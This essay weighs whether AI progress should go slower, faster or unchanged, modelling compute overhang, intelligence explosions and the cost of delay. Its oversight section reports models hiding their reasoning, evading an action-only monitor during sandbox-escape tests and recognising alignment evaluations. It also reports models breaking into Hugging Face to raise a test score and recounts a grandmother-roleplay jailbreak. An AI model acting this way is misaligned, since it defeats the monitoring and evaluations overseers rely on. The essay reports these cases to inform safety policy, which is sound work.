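If AI training stopped completely but companies kept buying chips, their computing capacity would keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If total capacity grew at the same rate as these additions, companies would have 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as much after a two-year halt. Epoch AI finds that the record capacity for a single data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it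 would be about 11 times as high after two years.

Six times the capacity would immediately make up only part of the two years, because AI progress also comes from better software, including training methods and data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an analysis of what happens when AI does AI research, estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that software efficiency doubles about every six months, or fourfold a year. Combined with 2.5-fold annual growth in capacity, that multiplies what developers can do with their computers by ten each year, or by a hundred in two years. If progress is proportional to the number of doublings, the 6.25-fold growth in capacity is worth about 40% of the lost two years, or ten months.

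The table shows a two-year halt under different assumptions. The last column gives the progress developers could make from the overhang and any new software once they resumed training.

| What happens during the halt | Capacity at the end | Progress available afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chips grow 2.5-fold a year and software research stops | 6.25 times | 10 months |
| Chips grow 2.5-fold a year and software research continues at half its pace | 6.25 times | 17 months |
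| Chips grow only 1.5-fold a year and software research stops | 2.25 times | 4 months |
| Companies stop adding capacity and software research stops | No change | None |

The rows with slower chip growth reflect the main reply to the overhang argument, which is that a slowdown may reduce investment in chips. Companies buy chips partly because they expect better models to bring in more money, so they would have less reason to buy them if those models were years away. This reply is stronger for a long halt than for a short one, because companies order data centres well in advance. It is weaker if people are still adopting existing AI quickly, because companies would then need chips to run it, and could switch many of them to training when the slowdown ended.

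Another reply is that developers would need time to use the extra capacity. Forethought notes that the longest phase of training a leading model can take several months. Researchers may also lack methods suited to the larger scale, because some algorithms work only with more computing power than anyone has had before. This would delay the jump, but it might also leave many easy discoveries for the first researchers to work at that scale.

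The overhang builds up more gradually in the half-speed case. If chip capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, by January 2032 it would be about 98 times its January 2027 level. If normal progress were steady, AI would by then be only as capable as it would otherwise have been in mid-2029, when chip capacity would have been about 10 times the starting level. Developers would therefore have about 10 times as much chip capacity as they would normally have had with AI that capable. Returning the dial to normal over several years would spread out the jump, but the half-speed case doesn't include a gradual return.

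### Rival countries and companies

Turning down a worldwide dial would keep rivals in the same order but lengthen the time between them. At half speed, a company six months behind another would take a year to reach the leader's present level. A country with the best military AI would keep each advantage for twice as long, which would reassure some people and alarm others, depending on the country.

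The dial doesn't slow everything that determines who is ahead. Spies could still steal models at the usual rate, and governments could still build chip factories. Suppose country A has four times as many chips as country B, but A's total grows 2.5-fold a year while B's triples. In the middle of 2029, A would still have about 2.5 times as many chips as B. At half speed, the AI capabilities that the baseline reaches by then would arrive in January 2032, when A would have only about 1.6 times as many. The slower setting would delay powerful AI until B was closer to A in chips, even though it wouldn't change how many chips either country had on any date.

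If B were falling behind, the delay would help A instead. This calculation also assumes that neither country changes its plans in response to the other, but in reality they would.

A slower setting would also affect some companies more than others. A company that depends on having the newest model would struggle to justify its spending if new models improved half as fast. One that makes money by fitting existing models into hospitals or factories might do better, because its products would take longer to go out of date. By 2032, the leading developers could be different companies with different attitudes to safety, even though the dial had slowed them all equally.

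### Adaptation by institutions

Parliaments, courts and schools usually respond to what AI has already done. Suppose a new capability appears, a parliament takes three years to pass a law about it, and a more dangerous version arrives two years after the first. At the baseline, the law comes a year too late. At half speed, the dangerous version arrives after four years, a year after the law passes.

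This assumes that the parliament works at the same speed in both cases. If legislators feel less pressure and take five years, the law is a year late again. The more an institution relies on pressure to make it act, the less it gains from a slower setting. One with a fixed timetable, such as a school system that rewrites its curriculum every six years, gains more because it doesn't slow down when the news is less alarming.

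Adoption would also continue during the slowdown. A hospital could spend twice as long with each generation of AI before a better one replaced it, so its staff would learn more about the mistakes each one makes. But workers could still lose their jobs to existing models.

### When AI does the research

Most of these estimates assume a steady baseline, which is doubtful because AI is doing more and more of the research that improves AI. Forethought examines whether progress would keep accelerating, in a "software intelligence explosion", or fizzle out after developers built AI that could do every task in AI research and development. It assumes that the amount of computer hardware stays fixed from that point, so any further progress comes from software.

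A simple version of the model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Once it has written two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same hardware. Each further doubling needs more papers, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

Suppose each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling takes 6 papers, which two researchers write in 3 months. The third takes 18, which four researchers write in 4.5 months, so progress is slowing down. Now suppose each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers. The second takes 3 papers and 1.5 months, the third 4.5 papers and just over a month, and the doublings keep getting quicker. Taken literally, this model reaches infinite progress after eight months, since 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … adds up to 8. In reality, physical limits would stop it earlier.

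Outside the simple version, Forethought uses a number, *r*, for how many times software doubles each time the total research effort doubles. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If *r* is 1, progress is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first took a month, software would still improve about 30-fold within a year. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes only 63% as long, so a first doubling of one month would be followed by others of 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days.

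The evidence on *r* comes from how much research effort past improvements needed. Epoch AI's median estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and its central estimate for computer chess was 0.8. Forethought's best guess for AI software in general was between 1 and 4, partly because these figures leave out much of the benefit from making AI more capable as well as cheaper. It then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for the fixed hardware. This range allows for either an explosion or a fizzle, and Forethought concluded only that an explosion was "at least decently likely".

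The assumption about hardware is the most important one. The historical estimates treat the number of researchers as the cause of better software, but those researchers also had more and more computers for experiments. If the extra computers caused much of the improvement, *r* would be lower when hardware stopped growing. Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can often predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Training time is another possible bottleneck, but developers could use some of each gain in efficiency to shorten training runs.

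These replies make an explosion plausible, but they can't show that such workarounds would keep pace with ever faster research. In practice, hardware would probably continue to grow, which makes rapid progress more likely than the model suggests. The model also leaves out deliberate attempts to slow down. Forethought compares these to the response to COVID, when governments imposed restrictions as cases rose and lifted them as cases fell. The baseline should include the possibility that people would similarly hold AI back whenever its progress frightened them and relax when it didn't.

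If governments stopped all growth in hardware just as AI became able to do its own research, Forethought would expect a year or so of progress at about today's rate, even in the case of a fizzle. This matters for designing a pause, because freezing hardware growth avoids an overhang but doesn't turn the dial to zero.

The half-speed case would also be very different if the baseline were explosive. With *r* at 3 and a first doubling of one month, software at the baseline would double five times in about 73 days. At half speed, it would double two and a half times in the same period, which is still about six times as fast as Forethought's 2025 estimate of one doubling every six months. A lever that halved the AI researchers' output would slow progress further. The first doubling would take two months, and software would double only about one and a third times in those 73 days, because each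 delayed improvement would also delay the next.

An accelerating baseline also reduces the time that safety researchers and governments gain by slowing AI down. Suppose the baseline would bring one unit of progress in 2027 and three in 2028, and a dangerous capability is one unit away. With the dial unchanged, the capability arrives at the end of 2027. At half speed, AI makes half a unit of progress in 2027 and the other half in the first four months of 2028. The delay is four months, compared with a year if the baseline had stayed at one unit a year. To gain the full year, a person would have to set the dial to a quarter of the baseline speed.

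## Reasons for slower, faster and unchanged progress

Two people may agree that a slower setting would give safety researchers more time and delay new drugs, but still want different settings. One may think AI is more dangerous than the other does, or expect the researchers to make better use of the time.

### Slower, because oversight is falling behind

AI developers already have trouble controlling the systems they build, and more capable systems are on the way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that progress had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems". It added that risks were now emerging earlier, while developers were still building the systems.

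One of these practices is monitoring. Nobody can guarantee that an AI agent will always behave as intended, so developers often have a second AI model check its work. This monitor reads the agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and tries to block harmful actions. After May 2026, AISI tracked how easy unreleased models were to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

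AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves the monitor with less to read. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent ones more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, so its good behaviour in those tests is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. AISI doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

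These findings support a slower setting only if researchers can use the extra time to develop another kind of oversight. Models seem to be losing these properties as they become more capable, so at half speed they would still lose them, only later. The case for slowing down is strong for someone who expects researchers to succeed in that time, but someone who expects them to fail has a reason to freeze AI progress instead.

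In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Mowshowitz recounts that OpenAI had been training models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the break-in. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

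One could see this as a failure of ordinary security, which a company could fix at any speed of AI progress. Ball takes a similar view. He thinks that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well", although by prudence he means a collective effort by many organisations, not just better security. Mowshowitz replies that companies weren't managing even moderate prudence, and that it wouldn't be enough if AI came to outperform people at almost everything. They disagree mainly about what superintelligence would be like. Ball nevertheless signed the open letter on pacing, since preparing to slow down is something a moderately prudent society might do.

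A person who wants more time should be able to explain what it is for. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, would use it to develop better ways of understanding what happens inside AI models, stronger controls on them, experienced outside auditors, and preparations against biological attacks. A slowdown would help some of these more than others. Auditors can't gain experience in a month, however much money they have. Preparing for biological attacks depends more on whether governments will pay for it, and a government that neglects the problem now might still neglect it if AI progressed at half the speed.

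### Slower, because people need time to react

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) explains how fast change could be dangerous in itself. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, just as a driver with perfect brakes still needs time to press the pedal. If AI makes events move too quickly for that, people will no longer be choosing what happens to them, and the result is likely to be bad by human standards.

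AI Impacts distinguishes several kinds of speed. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, and developers may release new systems in quick succession. AI may also invent other technologies quickly, including weapons, and all this may make society change faster. Turning the dial down would slow the arrival of new systems, and probably new inventions and social change, but an existing system that trades shares in milliseconds would keep trading at the same speed.

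Samuel Hammond, another commentator Mowshowitz quotes, argues that human slowness used to provide some of this reaction time by accident. Companies needed months to develop each new model, during which other people could test the previous one and fix the weaknesses it had exposed. Hammond warned in the summer of 2026 that once AI does all the research, companies might make as much progress every 24 hours as they had recently made in three to six months. He wants them to agree on artificial "buffers" between large improvements.

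Hammond's forecast is extreme, but it shows a weakness of the half-speed setting. If improvements come three months apart, halving the speed gives people three more months to react to each one, but if they come a day apart, it gives them only one more day, which is useless to a parliament. Someone who expects progress as fast as Hammond describes should ask for a much lower setting, or for a fixed minimum time between improvements.

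Fast progress also makes warnings less useful. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worries that if dangerous systems arrive soon after the first serious accidents, researchers and governments won't have time to act on what they learned from them. The break-in at Hugging Face was in July, and in October AISI was still setting out which new practices developers most urgently needed.

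AI Impacts also lists replies to its own argument. One is that AI will speed up people's responses to danger along with the danger. This is plausible for computer security, where defenders can use AI to find faults before attackers do, but less so where the response depends on people and institutions, because a hospital still has to install the repair and a court still has to hear the witnesses. Another reply is that deliberate steering may never have had much to do with civilisation's survival. But for most of history nobody had the means to destroy civilisation, so its survival then is poor evidence that it could survive without much steering now.

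### Slower, because some mistakes are permanent

People can later speed up AI progress that is too slow, but nobody can undo human extinction if AI causes it. Thomas estimates, very approximately, a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction and another 30% chance of a future that falls radically short of what was possible. These figures support slowing down because he also believes that a slower pace would mostly just delay the benefits of AI.

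Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also appealed to the stakes when he wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). But few people would defend racing at all costs, so his remark doesn't settle how much delay would be worthwhile.

Delay would permanently harm some people, because a patient who dies in 2030 can't benefit from a cure in 2033. A high risk doesn't justify a slowdown unless slowing down would lower that risk enough. If Thomas's 40% stayed the same at half speed, the slower setting would postpone cures without improving anyone's long-term prospects, though it might also postpone the catastrophe and give everyone some extra years of life.

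### Faster, because waiting has victims

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor in AI companies, argued for faster progress in Clearer Thinking's *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023). He pointed out that billions of people have no doctor or little access to education, and said that AI would soon be able to offer a medical assistant and a tutor on every smartphone. He concluded that every month of delay meant more suffering and a lower quality of life.

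The argument has become weaker for Hoffman's own examples. AI models improved enormously between 2023 and 2026. A child who still has no AI tutor may need a better model less than a phone, an internet connection or a willing school, none of which the dial provides.

The argument is stronger for benefits that only future models could bring. Suppose that, with a steady baseline and the dial untouched, AI would become able to design a cure for some disease in January 2031. At double speed, this would happen in January 2029, and at half speed, in the middle of 2033. If the disease kills 100,000 people a year and drug trials take equally long in both cases, 450,000 more people would die at half speed than at double speed, and there may be many such diseases.

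Society may also be able to absorb new technology only so quickly, in which case extra speed is wasted. If a hospital needs five years to reorganise its work around one model, a better model three months later may not help it much. However, organisations can skip versions. A hospital that starts in 2029 can begin with the best model of 2029, which will be better if progress has been faster. It still can't skip the retraining and the job losses, which may be harder to manage if they come all at once.

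### Faster, because AI could reduce other dangers

AI isn't the only threat to humanity, and more capable AI might help with the others. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord make a similar argument about raising human intelligence by safe and affordable means. They say the risks of doing so must be weighed against the risks it would reduce, because more intelligent people would be better at stopping pandemics and at noticing threats that nobody has understood yet. *The Speed Dilemma*, a blog post that presents both sides of the debate on pausing AI, mentions asteroid impacts as another danger that AI might help prevent.

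If the dangers are natural, this is a weak reason to oppose a short slowdown. Humanity has lived with asteroids and natural pandemics for its whole history, so the chance that one of them would end civilisation during an extra two and a half years must be small. Human-made dangers are more urgent, but AI may make them worse. When Senator Bernie Sanders called on companies to pause in August 2026, he cited news that AI had been used to create new viruses. The same kind of ability might help somebody develop a vaccine. Whether faster progress would be safer therefore depends on whether defenders would benefit before attackers, which isn't guaranteed.

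Bostrom and Ord also think that people underestimate benefits they can't imagine. They picture a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could have foreseen some of the dangers, but not literature, music or modern medicine. Supporters of fast AI progress could use the same example, though it fits AI less well. The tribe would have become more intelligent themselves, whereas people who build a superintelligence may stay as they are and have to hope it shares the benefits.

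### Faster, because stronger systems teach more

Hoffman also argued that larger models are easier to align with what people want. If so, faster progress would bring safer systems sooner. He called the evidence for his claim a little better than a hypothesis and a little worse than a proof. At the time, people were tricking chatbots in ways that a more intelligent system might see through. One user, for example, got a recipe for napalm by asking ChatGPT to play a grandmother who used to read such recipes aloud at bedtime.

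The results from late 2026 make this argument look less promising. A model can become both harder to fool and harder to oversee. The intelligence that lets it see through the grandmother story may also help it recognise a safety test or keep its plans out of its written reasoning. Hoffman was talking mostly about users who try to misuse a well-behaved model, while AISI's findings are about models that might misbehave on their own, which is the more serious problem if AI becomes very capable.

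Hoffman's argument that people learn to live with a technology by using it and adjusting as they go, and that stopping until everything is ready doesn't work, is harder to dismiss. Ball similarly claims that researchers have to build large parts of an advanced system to find out whether it is safe. But both points are mainly objections to a complete halt. At half speed, people would have longer to learn from each generation of AI. Anyone who defends doubling the speed on these grounds would have to show that people learn little from a model after its first few months.

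### Arguments that don't survive the dial

Some common reasons for going faster depend on who is in the lead. Hoffman wanted the companies that were ahead at the time to stay ahead, because he thought their leaders cared about safety. *The Speed Dilemma* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who fears that "if we don't build fast enough" then "the authoritarian countries could win", but also that building too fast could be disastrous. Because the dial slows every developer equally, concerns about losing the lead matter only if rivals are gaining in some other way, such as by building more chip factories.

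According to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed the July letter, which Meta's own chief scientist had signed. He argued that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation was the more dangerous course. This is a serious objection to an authority that would enforce a slowdown, but the dial could slow progress without one.

Mowshowitz suggests that the two sides may want more similar speeds than they realise. He thinks opponents of the letter expect AI to progress quickly by historical standards, but not nearly as quickly as many signatories do. Both groups want better chatbots, doctors and science. Someone who opposes a slowdown because they expect steady improvement might want one if they expected a new generation of AI every week. Few of the people who say AI should go "fast" have explained why it should go faster than it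 otherwise would.

### Unchanged, because people have made plans

A common argument for leaving the dial alone is that people have already made plans around the pace they expect. Power companies are building plants to supply data centres, and universities are redesigning their courses. If AI progress slowed, some of the plants would have too few customers, and if it sped up, some of the courses would be out of date before the first students finished them. Either change could do harm even if a different pace would have been better from the beginning.

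Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system. Few people doubt that it is better than US units, but the costs of switching might outweigh the benefits. They think people often exaggerate such costs, since they occur only once and the benefits last. That reply is weaker in the half-speed case, where people would have to adjust twice, to a slower pace in 2027 and a faster one in 2032.

The difficulty of adjusting also depends on how far the dial moves. Slowing progress by 5% would disrupt hardly anyone's plans, so anyone who relies on this argument should say whether they would accept a small change. The baseline may also disrupt plans more than a slowdown would. If AI progress is about to become twice as fast, a university that has planned for the present rate would be better off if the dial halved that speed. The argument supports whatever pace people have prepared for, which need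 not be the baseline.

### Unchanged for now, because a slowdown may be worth more later

A slowdown might do more good when AI is closer to having dangerous capabilities. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI company employees, asks only for "the option to buy time". Huxiu reports that OpenAI's statement supporting the letter also described the need for a slowdown as a future one.

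There are good reasons to delay a slowdown. A slowdown in 2029 would give safety researchers as much extra time as one in 2027, but with models much closer to the dangerous ones. They would also have better AI assistants and a clearer idea of what could go wrong. People would get the benefits of weaker systems without delay.

If AI progress speeds up, a later slowdown would also gain more time than an earlier one. Suppose AI would advance by one unit in 2027 and by three units a year from 2029 onwards. A year at half speed in 2027 would reduce progress by half a unit. From 2029, AI would make half a unit of progress in two months, so new capabilities would arrive two months late. A year at half speed in 2029 would reduce progress by one and a half units and delay later capabilities by six months, three times as long.

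This calculation assumes that progress would speed up in 2029 whatever happened in 2027, perhaps because many new data centres were due to open. That fits the half-speed case, which halves the baseline rate on each date. But if progress speeds up because AI does more of the research, a real slowdown in 2027 would also postpone the acceleration. The delay would then still be six months in 2029, and waiting would have no advantage of this kind.

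People who wait may miss the right moment to act. If models are becoming harder to monitor, developers may not know how dangerous their latest system is. The moment may also be short, because explosive progress in software could be too fast for a government that takes a few months to decide whether to act. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI and signed the letter, worries that margins for error will become "increasingly small".

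Some people think it's already time to slow down. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, said after the July break-in that it wasn't rational for anyone at a leading company to be working on making AI more capable. Mowshowitz wasn't convinced, but he was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. Anyone who wants to wait before slowing down should be able to describe what would change their mind, because otherwise they might put it off forever.

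The argument for waiting to slow AI is also weaker for a magic dial than in politics. Voters and companies may tolerate only one slowdown, so it would be foolish to use it too early. The dial doesn't depend on their tolerance, so a person could use it to slow AI in 2027 and again in 2029. They have a reason to wait only if the benefits lost in 2027 are greater than the safety gained. Someone who believes that might even turn the dial up now, while AI is relatively safe, and turn it down later.

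### The reversal test

Another explanation for choosing "unchanged" is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Bostrom and Ord describe a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% chose the reliable service. The two groups are unlikely to have wanted such different things by chance.

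Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to detect this bias. It applies to anything that can vary continuously, such as average intelligence or the pace of AI progress:

1. Find someone who thinks that changing it in one direction would make things worse overall.
2. Ask them about a change in the opposite direction.
3. If they think that would be worse too, ask them to explain why no change could improve on the present value.
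4. If they can't explain it, suspect status quo bias.

The test relies on the idea of a local optimum, which is a value from which any small change would make things worse. Most values aren't local optima. If the pace of AI could be anything from zero to ten times the baseline, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the baseline were better than all nearby speeds. So a person who would refuse to make AI either 5% faster or 5% slower should explain why. The test doesn't prove them wrong, and Bostrom and Ord stress that people can often give a good explanation.

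People who want a different pace pass the test easily, but they can still be wrong. Someone who wants faster AI progress because they enjoy novelty has no status quo bias, but may still have a bad reason. The bias also doesn't seem to dominate people's answers about AI. Only about a quarter of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 chose the current speed, while a much larger share of the California customers chose to keep the service they had.

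### Ways to answer the test

Someone could reply that something already keeps the pace of AI close to its best value. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of answer for the size of the human heart, because evolution would have selected against hearts that were much too large or too small. Competition might similarly keep the pace of AI near its best value, since companies that move too slowly lose customers and those that move too hastily sell products that fail.

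But competition favours whatever helps companies to succeed, just as evolution favours whatever helps animals to reproduce, even if it makes them miserable. A company wouldn't suffer all the harm from a disaster its model caused, which encourages it to go too fast, but it also wouldn't receive all the benefit of a cure its model helped to find, which encourages it to go too slowly. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The AI company employees who wrote *Pacing the Frontier* don't think competition is finding the right speed either, and they describe "intense competitive pressure" on companies not to slow down on their own.

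Someone could instead argue from risk that if a change might do great harm and could do only a little good, it may be wise to leave things alone even if they aren't ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that a change may also have unexpected benefits, so uncertainty supports the status quo only if the possible harms, weighted by their probabilities, outweigh the possible benefits. Leaving the AI dial alone also doesn't keep the world as it is, because the baseline leads quickly to systems nobody has experience with. A cautious person might well consider a slowdown the smaller risk.

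A better answer is that the dial's settings are too far apart. Suppose the future would be worth 60 points with the dial unchanged, 50 at half speed, 45 at double speed and 63 at four-fifths of the baseline speed. Someone who prefers the baseline to both half and double speed is correct, even though the baseline isn't the best speed. They only have to believe that the best speed lies between half and double speed, which isn't a remarkable coincidence. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that their test is less decisive for very large changes. The test is a much stronger challenge to someone who also refuses four-fifths.

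People who want to save a slowdown for later think they will be in a better position to choose a pace in a year or two, and they don't claim that the baseline is the best one. But if they could cancel a slowdown at any time, they would still have to explain why they wouldn't start a small one now.

### Running the test twice

Bostrom and Ord also offer a stronger version, the double reversal test. They imagine a poison in the water supply that will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists have a safe therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and most people would want to use it. Years later, the poison disappears, and the therapy leaves people more intelligent than they were at the start. It would be absurd to put poison back in the water to prevent this. But then the therapy seems like a good idea even if nobody had been poisoned.

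The test can be adapted to AI. Suppose an earthquake damages chip factories and will slow AI progress by a tenth, and governments should restore the old pace by funding research into more efficient software. A few years later the factories reopen, so AI will progress faster than it did before the earthquake. Someone who thinks governments should not then cut the funding to bring the pace back down has a reason to want faster progress today, even without an earthquake.

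Suppose a lucky discovery is about to make progress a tenth faster, and governments offset the speedup by requiring longer safety tests. Later, the discovery stops speeding up progress, so keeping the longer tests would make progress slower than it was originally. Someone who would still keep the tests has a reason to want slower progress today.

Many people would probably want to keep both the research funding and the safety tests. Keeping the funding supports going faster and keeping the tests supports going slower, so these answers conflict if they are views about pace. But such people may simply like efficient software and careful testing. Bostrom and Ord's example avoids this problem because people have no reason to want the poison for its own sake. It is hard to find an example about AI that changes only the pace, which is why the magic dial is useful.

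### Is a preference for the status quo always a mistake?

Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test needs modifying, that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they thought. The test is also awkward to apply to the pace of AI because the baseline changes, unlike a fixed value such as average height. For example, AI agents' time horizons now double much faster than they used to. Someone who thought the pace was ideal in 2023 and still thinks so has approved of two quite different speeds, and needs to explain why the ideal pace rose by as much as the actual one.

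In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel raises a deeper objection, that preferring the status quo can be fully rational. One possible reason is that valuable things that already exist deserve some loyalty, even when a replacement would be better. For example, few people would call it a bias to refuse to exchange an old friend for a slightly kinder and funnier stranger.

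*Against Conservatism About Value*, a critic's blog post, replies that this idea turns status quo bias into a theory. Psychologists already know that people irrationally favour what they have, so a principle that justifies this preference is suspicious. This is a fair reason to doubt people's intuitions about the principle, but it doesn't explain away every case, and many people still find the example of the friend convincing.

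Even if Nebel is right, his argument gives little support to leaving the dial alone. People don't cherish the pace of AI progress the way they cherish a friend, a craft or a close-knit town. If the baseline would change or destroy many of the things they do cherish, someone who wants to conserve those things has more reason to turn the dial down.

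## Calculating the best setting

One way to weigh these reasons is to put numbers on how dangerous advanced AI would be, how much safer a delay would make it, and what people would lose by waiting. Nobody knows the true figures, and some critics doubt that such estimates mean anything. But trying different figures can quickly show which disagreements would change the best setting.

### The price of a one-year delay

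Suppose AI will soon be powerful enough either to kill everyone or to give everyone a far longer and better life. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without a delay, *r* the amount by which a one-year delay would lower that chance, and *d* the share of living people who would die during that year. Suppose also that only people alive today count, and that an extra year of ordinary life is negligible compared with AI's benefits. The best choice is then whichever gives people the better chance of living to receive those benefits.

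Without the delay, that chance is 1 − p. With the delay, a person has to survive the year and then AI has to go well, so the chance is (1 − d)(1 − p + r). The delay is worthwhile if

(1 − d)(1 − p + r) > 1 − p,

which rearranges to

r > d(1 − p) / (1 − d).

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. If p is 10%, the threshold is 0.0075 × 0.9 / 0.9925, or about 0.7 percentage points. A year's delay would therefore have to cut the risk from 10% to about 9.3% to be worth the deaths.

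About 1.9% of people would die during the full two-and-a-half-year delay in the half-speed case, so the slowdown would have to lower a 10% risk by about 1.7 percentage points to offset those deaths.

The threshold depends on how high the risk is to begin with:

| Risk without a delay | Reduction needed from a one-year delay | Share of the risk that this removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
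| 10% | 0.68 points | 7% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.08 points | 0.1% |

Delay does less harm when the risk is high, because the people who die while waiting would probably not have lived to enjoy the benefits anyway. If the risk is low, a delay has to remove most of it to be worthwhile. If p is smaller than d, even a delay that removed the risk completely would cause more deaths than it prevented.

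The same reasoning applies to going faster. If AI arrived a year earlier, people who would have died that year could benefit from it, but researchers would have less time to make it safe. At a 10% risk, the earlier arrival is worthwhile if it adds less than d(1 − p), or about 0.7 percentage points, to the risk. So someone who thinks a year of safety research lowers the risk by a full point should turn the dial down, and someone who thinks it lowers the risk by a tenth of a point should turn it up.

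The comparison must be repeated for each further year, because researchers will probably make the easiest improvements first. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and each year of research removes a tenth of what is left. The first year lowers it by 1 point and the fourth by 0.73, both enough to justify waiting. The fifth would lower it by only 0.66 points, below the threshold of 0.71, so people should wait four years.

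This small model leaves out future generations, disasters short of extinction, fates worse than death, and the value of the year people spend waiting. Dangers unrelated to AI are easy to add. If there is a 0.2% chance that a war or pandemic will kill everyone during the year, d rises from 0.75% to about 0.95%, and a delay has to bring a larger benefit to be worthwhile.

### If future people count

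In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) takes the view of a total utilitarian, who wants the total amount of well-being to be as large as possible. On this view, a happy life has the same value whether it is lived now or in a billion years. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about ten trillion stars, and supposes that about ten billion people could live around each. Every second's delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

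This seems like an overwhelming reason to hurry, but Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Suppose the future would last T years, each as good as the last, and the chance of reaching it is P. A delay of t years that raises this chance by r is worthwhile if

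(P + r)(T − t) > P × T, or t < T × r / (P + r).

If T is a billion years and P is 90%, one percentage point of extra safety is worth a delay of about 11 million years, consistent with Bostrom's figure of over 10 million. To be worthwhile, a one-year delay needs to lower the risk by only about one part in a billion. A person who accepts these assumptions should therefore turn the dial down for almost any gain in safety.

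Many people don't accept these assumptions. Someone may think that death is bad but that it isn't bad if possible people never exist. Discounting, which means giving less weight to benefits the later they come, also changes the result. Bostrom thinks his conclusion still holds with some discounting, but at a constant rate of 1% a year, an endless future is worth only as much as 100 years at full value. A year's delay would then lose about 1% of that value, so it would have to lower a 10% risk by 0.9 percentage points to break even.

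A total utilitarian who doesn't discount must also consider other dangers during a delay. If these have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, a one-year delay must lower a 10% risk from AI by at least 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile. This threshold is about a million times higher than one part in a billion, but still much lower than the threshold for people who count only the living. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) explores this trade-off between AI and other dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that people who valued only their own survival should accept even more risk.

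### If only living people count

*Astronomical Waste* noted that someone who cares only about existing people can't simply put safety first, because those people may die of old age while they wait. Bostrom's 2026 paper works out what such a person should do. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", where the condition is ordinary ageing and disease.

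He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If people had to choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching would increase life expectancy whenever

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

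or whenever the risk was below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The more relevant version for the dial lets people choose when to launch. The risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate k. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. If the launch comes after t years, life expectancy is

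(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt)) / m₁.

The first part is the ordinary life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance that a person survives until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest at

t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)],

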